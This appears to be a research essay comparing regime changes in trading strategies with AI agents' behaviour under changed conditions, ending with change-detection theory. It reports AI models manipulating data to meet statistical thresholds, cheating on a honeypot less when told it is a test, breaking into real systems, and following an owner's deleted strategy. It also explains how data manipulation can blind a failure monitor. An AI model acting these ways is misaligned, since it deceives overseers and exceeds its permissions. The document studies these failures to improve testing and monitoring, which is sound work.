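The agents also chased recent gains. They entered markets that had risen by more than 0.75 per cent in the past hour about two and a half times as often as they would have by chance. On average, prices had gained 1.4 per cent in the four hours before entry and barely changed in the four hours after. The agents were following trends over a few hours, but there was no trend to profit from at that horizon. The platform's display encouraged this by showing each agent the three biggest gainers. Agents picked the third-ranked market 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the display did not show.

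### Ignoring the regime or misreading it

A trend rule gives the wrong signal for a while after the market turns, and a faster signal would shorten the delay. The second fleet ignored the regime when it set leverage, so faster or better information about volatility would have changed nothing. Its behavior stayed the same as its results got worse, so a monitor that looked for unusual leverage would have raised no alarm, but one that tracked market volatility could have.

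The flat leverage in the DX fleet results from the owner, the settings and the model together, so it doesn't show that language models in general ignore volatility. The owners largely determined the leverage, and a human trader with a standing instruction to use a leverage of 5 would have produced the same flat leverage. Wang's agents, which chose how much to hold in stocks, sold as the market fell.

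The bands also mix different markets and days. Many trades in the most volatile band may have been in small coins with sharp price swings, during the same week as the trades in the calmest band. The table is good evidence that the agents did not adjust leverage to volatility, but only indirect evidence of what they would do if conditions changed across a whole market. All the trades come from 47 days, and positions opened on the same day share the same market moves. Barton and colleagues estimate that treating the trades as independent would make the margins of error about two and a half times too narrow.

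Other limits come from the platform. Most of the trades were simulated, with no slippage (the cost of getting a worse price than the one quoted) and no funding payments, which holders of real perpetual futures pay or receive. The simulated exchange also liquidated positions about twice as late as the real one would, so real liquidation rates would probably be higher. On 22 July, 86 of the 91 active agents used the same model, qwen3.7-plus. Barton and colleagues run the platforms they are assessing, but they report that the second fleet lost money and withdraw three of their own earlier findings, which makes bias toward favourable results less of a worry.

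Some agents also acted on outdated instructions. One opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. Agents that wrote to their memory more often earned less. This weakly supports the prediction that agents relying on their own history will do badly after a change, since losing agents may have had more to write about.

### Herding

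Of the first fleet's 3,454 active vaults, 1,544 bought a token called FEET within one hour on 1 March, although their agents had no way to communicate. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, an earlier paper on the same fleet, that the agents all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the volume and momentum that later agents saw, giving them a reason to buy. Of the 82 launch-day buyers who still held the token when the researchers checked, 89 per cent had lost money on it.

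Selling came in waves too. In the largest, vaults made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents. The group counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. That threshold is low because the fleet made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, or roughly eight per token every ten minutes, so a moderately busy period could meet it. The FEET episode is much stronger evidence of herding, because nearly half the fleet made the same trade within an hour.

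The cause is less certain, because the agents shared a model, a prompt template and a data feed, and the group does not separate the effects of the three. People also rush to buy rising tokens, and this closed market had no human traders for comparison.

When agents herd, they can create the market conditions they then face. Kurth and colleagues describe a similar effect among trend followers, who partly create the trends they profit from. A backtest on fixed historical prices can't include this effect, so an agent that passed when tested alone could face a different market once thousands of copies were trading beside it. The effect was large in a market of 12 memecoins where the agents did all the trading, but it should be small for small accounts trading shares in large companies.

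### Contests in rising markets

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model divided simulated money among 15 large US stocks and cash, and separately among bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events. All 21 gained between 1.8 and 6.3 per cent in stocks. They could not sell short, so these gains mostly reflect a rising market. The results include neither trading costs nor a comparison with buy and hold. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, including GPT-4.1, which lost 34 per cent despite having the best return in stocks.

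The agents adjusted to the market much as Wang's did. Their average cash share fell from 17 to 7.5 per cent during a technology rally in August, and most agents raised theirs again after the market fell sharply on 10 October. But when Yu and colleagues recalculated the stock returns using each agent's portfolio from two days earlier, the results barely changed, so the adjustments added little to stock returns over the period.

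Agent Market Arena includes buy and hold as a baseline. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined four agent designs with five language models and ran all 20 versions through August and September 2025. The table shows how many earned more than buy and hold.

| Asset | Buy and hold (%) | Best version (%) | Versions ahead of buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9 | +40.8 | 0 of 20 |
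| Ether | +18.6 | +39.7 | 5 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7 | +5.0 | 2 of 20 |
| BioMarin (a drug company) | −6.9 | +23.7 | 16 of 20 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently outperform buy and hold, but in their figures the agents do so only on the one asset that fell. Agents that are often short or out of the market would produce this pattern without any skill. The newsletter AI Street, which interviewed two of the researchers, reports that most agents still struggle to beat buy and hold.

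The scoring may exaggerate the pattern. The published formula gives an agent zero return on any day it answers "hold", even though the instructions define "hold" as keeping the current position. This would make agents look worse on rising assets and better on falling ones.

One design, HedgeFundAgent, had identical returns with all five models. It kept betting that prices would fall while market sentiment was optimistic, and lost 29 per cent on Tesla. As in the DX fleet, the set-up around the model largely determined the position. The five versions that were ahead on ether were all HedgeFundAgent, so they count as one result.

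### Contests in which the market turned

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures. It ran for 17 days from 18 October 2025, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. By 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. The market then turned, and *Zero alpha* (2025) reports that all the models started losing money.

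ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Qwen and $10,489 for DeepSeek, so both had lost at least 39 per cent of what they held a week earlier. If the contest had stopped then, on 27 October, these two models would have looked far more successful. The other four finished with between $4,126 and $5,799, and the six together lost about 30 per cent of their starting capital.

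Even those early gains were weak evidence of skill. *Zero alpha* simulated random trading with similar leverage and found that about one run in ten matched the best model's gains up to that point. The best of six independent random traders would match that model nearly half the time.

Some models also had a persistent directional bias. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever sold short, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did so much more often, and all four lost money.

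Nof1's next round began on 19 November 2025, according to Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets. Eight models traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests. According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), they lost about a third of their money overall, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Overtrading and leverage may explain some of the losses. In one contest, Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok made 158 under the same prompt.

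A separate seven-week contest with simulated money started on the same day. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 4.3 per cent by 9 January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7 per cent and GPT-5 lost 1.0 per cent. Both sold during a dip in November and missed much of the recovery, as a trend follower might. DeepSeek-V3 bought during the dip and gained 14.2 per cent.

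This only modestly supports the prediction that losses cluster at turning points. GPT-5 finished 5.3 points behind the fund, which is about the average gap Wang found between two runs of the same model. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference between models to how the models reason, but this is hard to establish from one run of each.

### How stable the results are

The 2026 contests with published results lasted no longer than those of 2025, although longer ones would help. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade US stocks and cryptocurrencies with simulated money from 13 April to 13 May 2026. They tested four set-ups, including ones that added a memory or a set of trading rules. In each set-up, one model overtook another in total return between 19 and 29 times. Five models make ten pairs, so the average pair changed places about two or three times in the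 month.

Having a memory did not reliably help the agents learn from the market. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one entry all month. Adding a memory raised returns for two models and lowered them for three, although it reduced the worst drawdown for four of the five. Zhao and colleagues had only one run per model, so they can't rule out luck as the reason for these differences.

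Results were also mostly poor across a wider group of contests. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models live in US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and found that most had poor returns and weak risk management. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 AI trading contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. Reading only about the winners therefore gives far too favourable an impression.

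Agents can also act differently when nothing in the market has changed. Barton and colleagues gave models the same recorded market situations three times and required them to choose a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 per cent of situations, and two Qwen models did so in about 90 to 95 per cent. The changes had no measurable effect on the quality of the trades, but they make a real change in behaviour harder to detect. An owner who sees different orders after the market turns needs to know how much the orders would have varied anyway.

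## AI systems outside finance: experiments and deployed systems under changed conditions

Trading is an unusual job for an AI agent because nobody knows the right decision in advance and much of the result is luck. If agents failed under changed conditions only in markets, the financial record would be a poor guide to AI in general. Video games allow a cleaner test because researchers can set the goal, change one condition at a time and run the same agent on thousands of levels.

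### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

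Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. They argue that this may be more dangerous than a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible, because a skilled agent can get much further towards a wrong goal.

During training, "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level, so more levels of that kind could not have shown which one the agent had learned. Similarly, the Henriksson–Merton test cannot distinguish market timing from constant market exposure when a sample contains no down months. When the coin was moved, the agent behaved as it had before but got different results, as momentum strategies did when markets rebounded.

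A success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeats the experiment, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels. But an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, and a baseline agent got it 55.5 per cent of the time. The 3.6-point difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Interpreting the agent's score therefore requires a passive benchmark, as it does for a timing rule.

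Langosco and colleagues also built a game that resembles a change of regime more closely, because only the ratio of keys to chests changes. The agent earned rewards for opening chests and used up one key on each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its rewards without increasing them.

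In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the error. In a training set of 100,000 levels, the number used in the 2023 paper, that is 2,000 levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins everywhere else. A computer can easily generate extra training levels, but trend followers cannot create extra bear markets.

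A little variety in training did not always stop agents from relying on the wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. They then trained other agents with the cheese spread over a wider area, and these agents still used location as a guide unless the area was quite large.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers designed the games to produce it. The agent's "goal" is also an interpretation. An agent that seems to be trying to move right might instead be heading for a tall wall, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

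### Language-model agents in different settings

A language-model agent learns about its situation mostly from text, and a different description of the same job can change what it does. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two nearly identical tasks. In both, the agent analyses raw experimental data, checks whether they meet statistical thresholds and writes a report. When the report was for a journal submission, the models misbehaved in 66.7 per cent of runs, frequently by manipulating the data to meet the thresholds. When it was for a research grant renewal, they misbehaved in 4.5 per cent.

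A developer who had tested only the grant version would have expected about one bad run in 22, then seen two in three in the other setting. The researchers singled out this pair for its striking gap, so most pairs of settings probably differ much less. They suggest that perceived risks, accountability or role expectations could explain the gap, but comparing two scenarios can't separate these explanations.

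*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) reports a more systematic experiment, which kept the model constant within each setting and changed only the operating context, meaning the instructions and information given to the model.

| Context | Quality of context | Behaviour score | Critical failures per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4.37 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Structured | 8.08 | 5.49 | 1.33 |
| Hardened | 8.68 | 5.16 | 1.56 |

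Structured context cut critical failures by about two-thirds. Hardened context scored higher for quality, but agents behaved slightly worse with it, so grading the instructions isn't enough to predict how agents will behave. Part of the overall effect is unsurprising, because an agent with poor instructions may lack something it needs to do the job.

Training can also leave a fault that appears only in some settings. Models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested versions of GPT-4o whose training mix contained different shares of insecure code. The models gave more misaligned answers when the prompt opened with coding-related text. Code templates tended to have the largest effect, and a note about a Python programmer had a more moderate one. A test with only ordinary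 questions would therefore understate the problem. The researchers created this fault on purpose, so the result shows what tests can miss, but not how often ordinary models have such faults.

Many existing tests would not detect a change in a model's values when it is given a different job. Researchers often measure those values by asking the model to choose between pairs of options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) points out that they have mostly checked whether the choices stay the same after incidental changes, such as adding unrelated text before the question. This is like testing a trend rule in several bull markets. Consistent answers show that the result is repeatable in that setting, but they are weak evidence of what the model would choose in a different job.

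### The test as a regime

An agent may be able to tell when it is being tested, and it can then follow a different policy in testing than in use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes the assumption, usually left unstated by testers, that the agent follows the same or nearly the same policy in both. A trend rule always meets this assumption, because it takes the same position on the same prices in a backtest and in live trading.

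The weighted sum from the theory section applies here too, with "being tested" as one of the regimes:

measured misconduct rate = w · c₁ + (1 − w) · c₀

Here w is the share of test runs that the model treats as tests, c₁ is its rate of misconduct in those runs, and c₀ is its rate in the others. If the model rarely treats ordinary use as a test, its rate of misconduct there will be close to c₀.

One experiment suggests how far apart the two rates can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported results from a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

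With rates of 7 and 34 per cent, a test that the model recognised half the time would show misconduct of about 20 per cent. More runs would make that figure more precise, but it would still understate c₀, the rate when the model does not suspect a test. The true c₀ may be above 34 per cent, because the model could have suspected a test without being told. But peralice calls the work tentative. It also tested only the most telling prompt change from an earlier experiment, so other hints of a test would probably make less difference.

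Anthropic's own tests point to the same problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Reviewers judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema (2026) takes these figures from the company's system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and rightly objects that the card hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43 per cent is a rough guide to w, but correcting the measured rate also requires the gap between c₁ and c₀.

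A model can also mistake real conditions for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had in fact connected the models to the open internet, and they broke into real systems. A model that makes this mistake may be less careful than usual, so testers can't assume that a model always behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

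### Zillow's house-price forecasts during the pandemic

The pandemic that began in 2020 changed conditions for many prediction systems already in use, and the American property company Zillow reported what this cost it. Its Zillow Offers programme bought, renovated and resold homes, which required forecasting prices three to six months ahead. On the company's November 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said it had tested the idea on historical data (Zillow Group, 2021). Its target was to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each home.

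The housing market froze briefly in 2020, and prices then rose at a rate Barton called unprecedented. Zillow's forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The programme made 5.8 per cent per home in the second quarter of 2021, but Zillow expected it to lose 5 to 7 per cent per home in the fourth. Zillow Group wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter, expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth, and closed the programme.

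The change in the market made Zillow's forecasts wrong, but the errors were expensive because the company had also decided to buy so many more homes. Zillow Group's accounts show that its inventory grew from $491 million to $3.76 billion in the first nine months of 2021. A 6 per cent loss on that inventory would have been about $29 million at the start of the period and $225 million at the end.

Other companies bought homes in the same market and did better, so market conditions alone are unlikely to explain Zillow's results. RISMedia (2021) reports that Opendoor made about 11 per cent per home sold in the third quarter, though Opendoor said that exceptional price rises had helped. RealTrends calculated that Opendoor and Offerpad both improved their net result per home in 2021, while Zillow's got worse even without the write-down. Zillow may therefore have had a worse model or bought less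 carefully. It also blamed a shortage of renovation capacity, which left it holding homes for longer and more exposed to price changes.

Zillow's losses took time to appear in its sales because it was buying about three homes for each one it sold. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Its second-quarter profit was already a sign that its price forecasts were inaccurate. At 5.8 per cent, the profit was almost three times the upper limit of Zillow's target range, and a forecast that is too low by that much is as inaccurate as one that is too high by the same amount. A company checking only for losses would have missed this error because the quarter looked very good.

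### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get past a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas.

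According to Technopolis News, the department called the repeated entries into active construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. A fleet can be dangerous in that one condition and still have a very good average safety record.

As a hypothetical example, suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, a driverless fleet has 0.2, and one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction closure. Even if the fleet's crash rate in closures were 100 times the human average, its overall rate would rise only to 0.21. As we would expect from the momentum record, an average can hide poor performance in a rare condition.

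The simplest explanation is that the cars kept driving as usual when a closure made their normal lane the wrong one. However, similar incidents had occurred in May, and Waymo had taken steps to correct the software before the new ones. Those fixes may have been too narrow, because construction sites vary much more than the position of a coin. The signs at this site may also have been poor, and a comparison with human drivers who passed it would help to settle that. The three entries can't be converted into a failure rate without a count of the closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly.

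### How far markets resemble other tasks

Because market data contain very little information for testing a strategy, the 12-month trend rule needs about 24 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Fable 5.2's drop in cheating from 34 to 7 per cent would reach that threshold with about 16 runs in each condition, which a developer can collect in far less than a year. Tests on any task with a clear right answer can therefore be much shorter than the financial record suggests.

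That advantage depends on someone checking the answers. An agent that manipulates experimental data reports that every threshold was met, and its owner may count that as a success. Zillow didn't know the result of each purchase until it sold the home. Tasks whose results are hard to check or slow to arrive are closer to trading than to CoinRun, so the financial record is a better guide to them.

Trading also differs from most of these AI tasks because competitors can make a successful strategy less effective. According to Kurth and colleagues, fast trend signals lost their value after 2009 because other traders changed how they supplied orders. A car that stops at a closed lane doesn't lose anything when other cars learn to do the same, and the coin in CoinRun keeps its value however many agents look for it.

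Some tasks outside trading also involve opponents or counterparties who respond to the system. Fraudsters change their methods when a detector improves. Zillow had a milder version of this problem. Only about one in ten serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it, and owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. A forecast that was right on average for all homes could therefore still have been too high for the homes Zillow bought. An AI system whose inputs depend on other people's choices can lose its advantage much as a trading rule does.

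AI developers' biggest advantage is that they can simulate conditions that have not yet occurred. Training on 2,000 varied levels would be enough to teach a CoinRun agent the right behaviour, whereas a stress test of a trading rule shows only what the rule would do. Test awareness threatens this advantage. The more artificial a simulated condition looks, the more likely a capable model is to treat it as a test, and the less its behaviour there reveals about how it behaves in use.

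AI agents also face many more kinds of conditions than a trend rule does. The input to the 12-month rule is one number, whereas a language-model agent's input includes the whole description of its job. If just 20 yes-or-no features of that description could matter, such as whether it contains code or mentions a journal, they would form more than a million combinations, and testing each one 16 times would take almost 17 million runs. Most combinations probably make no difference, but the journal and grant results suggest that developers can't always tell beforehand which ones do.

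Many copies of one agent can fail at the same time. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of making a serious error on a given day. If their errors are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 run the same software and meet the same condition, they may all fail on one day in a hundred. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, and testing a single agent would not distinguish them.

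The three Waymo cars in one closure were a small example of this, as was the rush into the FEET token. Trend-following funds also tend to hold similar positions, but they are less alike than copies of one system because separate firms use different rules and risk limits. One update can correct every copy of shared software, which makes repairs faster but also spreads any faulty correction. The closure incidents in the autumn came after Waymo had tried to fix the problem in the spring.

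## Theory: how fast a monitor can detect a change of regime

Developers can't test an agent in every condition it will meet, so its owner also needs a way to detect changes in conditions after release. A monitor compares each new result with what the old regime would normally produce. Because results are noisy, a sensitive monitor raises many false alarms, while a less sensitive one takes longer to detect a real change.

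A monitor can give fewer false alarms with surprisingly little added delay in detecting a change. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a monitor for measurements whose average rises by one standard deviation. On its loosest setting, the monitor had a 12 per cent chance of a false alarm and took about 7 observations to detect the change. On its strictest setting, a false alarm was more than 20,000 times less likely, and detection took about 28 observations.

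But a shift of one standard deviation is very large for a market. In another of their examples, the average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the monitor needed about 500 observations to detect it. When a strategy's Sharpe ratio falls from +1 to −1, its average daily return falls by about an eighth of a daily standard deviation.

### The cumulative-sum test

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a single observation falls outside fixed limits. It ignores earlier observations, so it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a better method in 1954, the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

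Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)]), starting from W₀ = 0

Here xₙ is the latest observation, f₀ is its probability under the old regime and f₁ its probability under the new one. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

Take an AI agent whose failure rate may rise from 1 to 3 per cent of tasks. A failure is three times as likely under the new rate, so it adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the total. A success is slightly less likely under the new rate, so it subtracts 0.020. One failure raises the total from zero to 1.10. Twenty successes then lower it to 0.69, a second failure raises it to 1.79, and 60 more successes lower it to 0.56. Another 28 successes would return it to zero.

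The monitor resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, because a negative sum would only mean that recent data look normal (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). Without the reset, an agent with a long good record would build up a large negative total, which evidence of a new fault would have to offset before the alarm could sound.

JMP, a maker of statistical software, compares the CUSUM with the single-observation monitor. The CUSUM takes about 10 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the single-observation monitor takes 44, even though the CUSUM has fewer false alarms. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single-observation monitor is slightly faster, at 2 observations compared with 2.6.

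### Why a cleverer test would not help much

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, formulated change detection as a problem with an optimal solution. The monitor's owner fixes the average time between false alarms, then minimises the average detection delay for the worst-case timing of the change and the worst-case data before it.

Lorden proved that the CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, however often the owner tolerates false alarms. No monitor using the same data, with the same limit on false alarms, can have a shorter worst-case delay.

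For the CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when the total is at zero, because the total then has the furthest to rise before it reaches the alarm threshold. *Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) defends this seemingly pessimistic measure for problems in which the timing of a change can depend on what has already happened. Markets fit that description, since momentum crashes follow large falls. So does fraud, since a fraudster may wait for a quiet period before trying something new.

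### The delay formulas

The delay depends mainly on K, the average evidence per observation that distinguishes the new regime from the old. K is the average of ln(f₁/f₀) under the new regime, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the mean shifts by d standard deviations, K = d²/2, so halving the shift cuts the evidence per observation to a quarter.

When each observation carries little evidence, the running total moves almost continuously. Hadjiliadis, Schaefer and Poor (2009), in *Quickest detection in coupled systems*, give the exact formulas for that case:

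time between false alarms = (eʰ − h − 1) / K

delay = (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / K

Raising h makes false alarms exponentially rarer but lengthens the delay only in proportion, which is why the trade-off can be so favourable.

JMP's figures can be used to check the formulas. Its chart detects shifts in both directions and gives a false alarm every 465 observations, so each side gives one about every 930. For a shift of one standard deviation, K is 0.5 and the formulas give a delay of 10.3 observations, compared with the 10.4 that JMP reports.

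A rougher first-order rule estimates the delay as ln(time between false alarms) / K. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives the guarantee behind this rule, which is that a threshold of h gives an average time between false alarms of more than eʰ. The guarantee is far too cautious for small shifts. For one false alarm in 2,520 days, the rule would set the threshold at 7.8, but when the Sharpe ratio falls from +1 to −1, the continuous formula gives about one false alarm in 1,250 years at that threshold. The first-order rule is more useful for large changes, where a few observations are enough to detect the change and the continuous formulas no longer apply.

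### Slow detection of changes in average return

Suppose a strategy has a volatility of 10 per cent a year and its Sharpe ratio falls from +1 to −1. Its mean daily return falls by 2/√252, or 0.126, daily standard deviations, which makes K about 0.0079. With one false alarm allowed every ten years (2,520 trading days), the first formula gives h = 3.19 and the second gives a delay of 281 trading days. The strategy loses 10 per cent a year after the change, so it loses about 11 per cent before the alarm.

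In this example, the CUSUM statistic W is the strategy's drawdown in different units, because a loss of one standard deviation in a day adds 0.126 to W and an equal gain subtracts 0.126. The best possible test for this change is therefore a rule that closes the strategy after a fixed fall from its peak. The table shows the trade-off, with returns added rather than compounded.

| Average time between false alarms | Drawdown limit (%) | Average delay (trading days) | Average loss before the alarm (%) |
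|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 | 92 | 3.6 |
| 10 years | 15.9 | 281 | 11.1 |
| 25 years | 20.0 | 381 | 15.1 |
| 100 years | 26.6 | 546 | 21.7 |

The loss is smaller than the drawdown limit because the strategy sometimes reaches a new peak after the change, and the drawdown then starts again from there.

The best row depends on the cost of a false alarm. If the owner stays out for six months after each one, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 gives up a return of about 5 per cent. Moving from one false alarm every ten years to one a year therefore costs about 4.5 points a year and saves 7.5 points at each real change, so it is worthwhile only if real changes come more often than about once every 20 months.

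A smaller change takes much longer to detect. Kurth and colleagues found that the Sharpe ratio of the fastest trend signal fell from 0.84 to 0.12 after 2009. K for that fall is about 0.001, so a monitor that raises one false alarm every ten years would take 825 trading days, more than three years, to detect it. At 10 per cent volatility, the strategy would still earn a little in that time, but about 24 percentage points less than its owner expected.

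Even then, the alarm would be weak evidence of a permanent break. If such breaks happen once in 50 years and false alarms once in ten, the owner will see about five false alarms for each real one.

The detection delay can also be longer than the regime. Bear markets, as Garg and colleagues define them, last about 46 trading days on average. A monitor that takes 281 days to detect poor returns would usually miss such a bear market or raise the alarm after it had ended.

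### Quick detection of changes in volatility

If volatility doubles, the evidence from each day is (3/8)x² − 0.69, where x is the day's return in old standard deviations. A day with no price change subtracts 0.69, a move of two standard deviations adds 0.81, and a move of three adds 2.68. After the change, the evidence averages K = 0.81 a day, about a hundred times the figure for the large fall in the Sharpe ratio.

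| Change | K per day | Delay (trading days) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio falls from +1 to −1 | 0.0079 | 281 | Continuous |
| Sharpe ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.12 | 0.0010 | 825 | Continuous |
| Volatility doubles | 0.81 | About 10 | First-order |
| Volatility halves | 0.32 | About 25 | First-order |

A monitor takes longer to detect the end of turbulence than its start, because quiet days are fairly common in a turbulent market, while very large moves are rare in a calm one.

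More frequent data would help a monitor detect a change in volatility sooner, but not a change in average returns. Jacquier (2013) notes that more frequent sampling makes an estimate of volatility more precise, whereas only a longer calendar span does so for the average return. Under the first-order rule, detecting a doubling of volatility takes about six months with monthly returns, compared with ten days with daily returns. For the fall in the Sharpe ratio from +1 to −1, the continuous formula gives the same delay with monthly data as with daily data.

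A fast alarm helps only if volatility is connected to the strategy's losses, as it is for cross-sectional momentum but not for the 12-month trend rule.

### An AI agent that fails more often

For the agent whose failure rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, K is 0.0132 per task. If the owner accepts one false alarm per 100,000 tasks, the continuous formulas give a threshold of 7.19 and a delay of about 470 tasks, while the first-order rule gives a delay of about 875 tasks. The lower figure is probably closer to the true delay, because the first-order rule again sets the threshold higher than necessary.

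At 3 per cent, an agent fails about 14 times in 470 tasks, compared with about five times at the old rate. If 100 copies of the agent face the same change and the monitor pools their results, each copy needs to complete only about five tasks before the alarm. The owner still sees about 14 failures by then, so running more copies speeds up detection but doesn't reduce the damage.

Watching for many different faults at once is harder. Hadjiliadis and colleagues studied a monitor that runs a separate CUSUM on each of N data streams and raises an alarm when any CUSUM reaches the threshold. If only one stream changes, keeping the overall false-alarm rate constant adds about ln(N)/K to the delay. With 20 types of failure, each as common as the one in the example, the added delay is about 230 tasks.

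### Loss before the alarm

A short delay isn't enough if the agent can do great damage in that time. The quantity that matters to the owner is

loss before the alarm = delay × loss rate + any single large loss

The loss rate is the average damage per day or per task under the new conditions, leaving out single large losses. The agent above fails 3 per cent of its tasks, so if each failure costs $100, it loses about $1,400 in 470 tasks. The delay must include the time it takes to learn the result of each task and to stop the agent.

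Late results can easily account for most of the delay in detecting a change. Suppose the agent completes 200 tasks a day and its owner learns whether each one succeeded only after 30 days. In those 30 days the agent completes another 6,000 tasks, and about 180 of them fail, compared with the 14 failures that the test itself needs. At the rate Zillow was buying homes in the third quarter of 2021, a three-month wait for sale prices meant about 9,700 more purchases, and a better statistical test would not have shortened that wait.

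Missed failures slow detection. If the owner recognises only half of the failures both before and after the change, the observed rate rises from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent and the delay grows from 470 to about 840 tasks. The problem is worse if the change also makes failures harder to recognise. If the owner caught every failure before the change but catches only a third afterwards, the observed rate stays at 1 per cent, K is zero, and the monitor gives no more alarms than before. An agent that manipulates data to meet a threshold, as some did in the journal-submission test, could produce this result.

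When failures are rare and severe, the number of failures before detection matters more than the number of tasks. If the rate rises from 1 to 3 per 100,000 tasks and the owner accepts one false alarm per 100 million tasks, detection takes around 470,000 tasks. The owner still sees about 14 failures before the alarm, and each may be a disaster.

The owner could instead stop the agent at the first severe failure. Under the old conditions, this would cause a false alarm about every 100,000 tasks. Under the new conditions, the agent would run for an average of about 33,000 tasks before stopping. This would reduce the number of severe failures from 14 to one, the minimum for a monitor that relies on severe failures.

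To do better, the monitor has to track something that happens before the harm. Suppose near misses rise from 1 to 3 per cent of tasks, and one near miss in a thousand turns into a severe failure. The monitor would raise the alarm after about 14 near misses, when there is only a 1.4 per cent chance that one of them has become a severe failure. This works only if near misses and severe failures increase together, because the monitor would miss conditions that cause a severe failure without a near miss.

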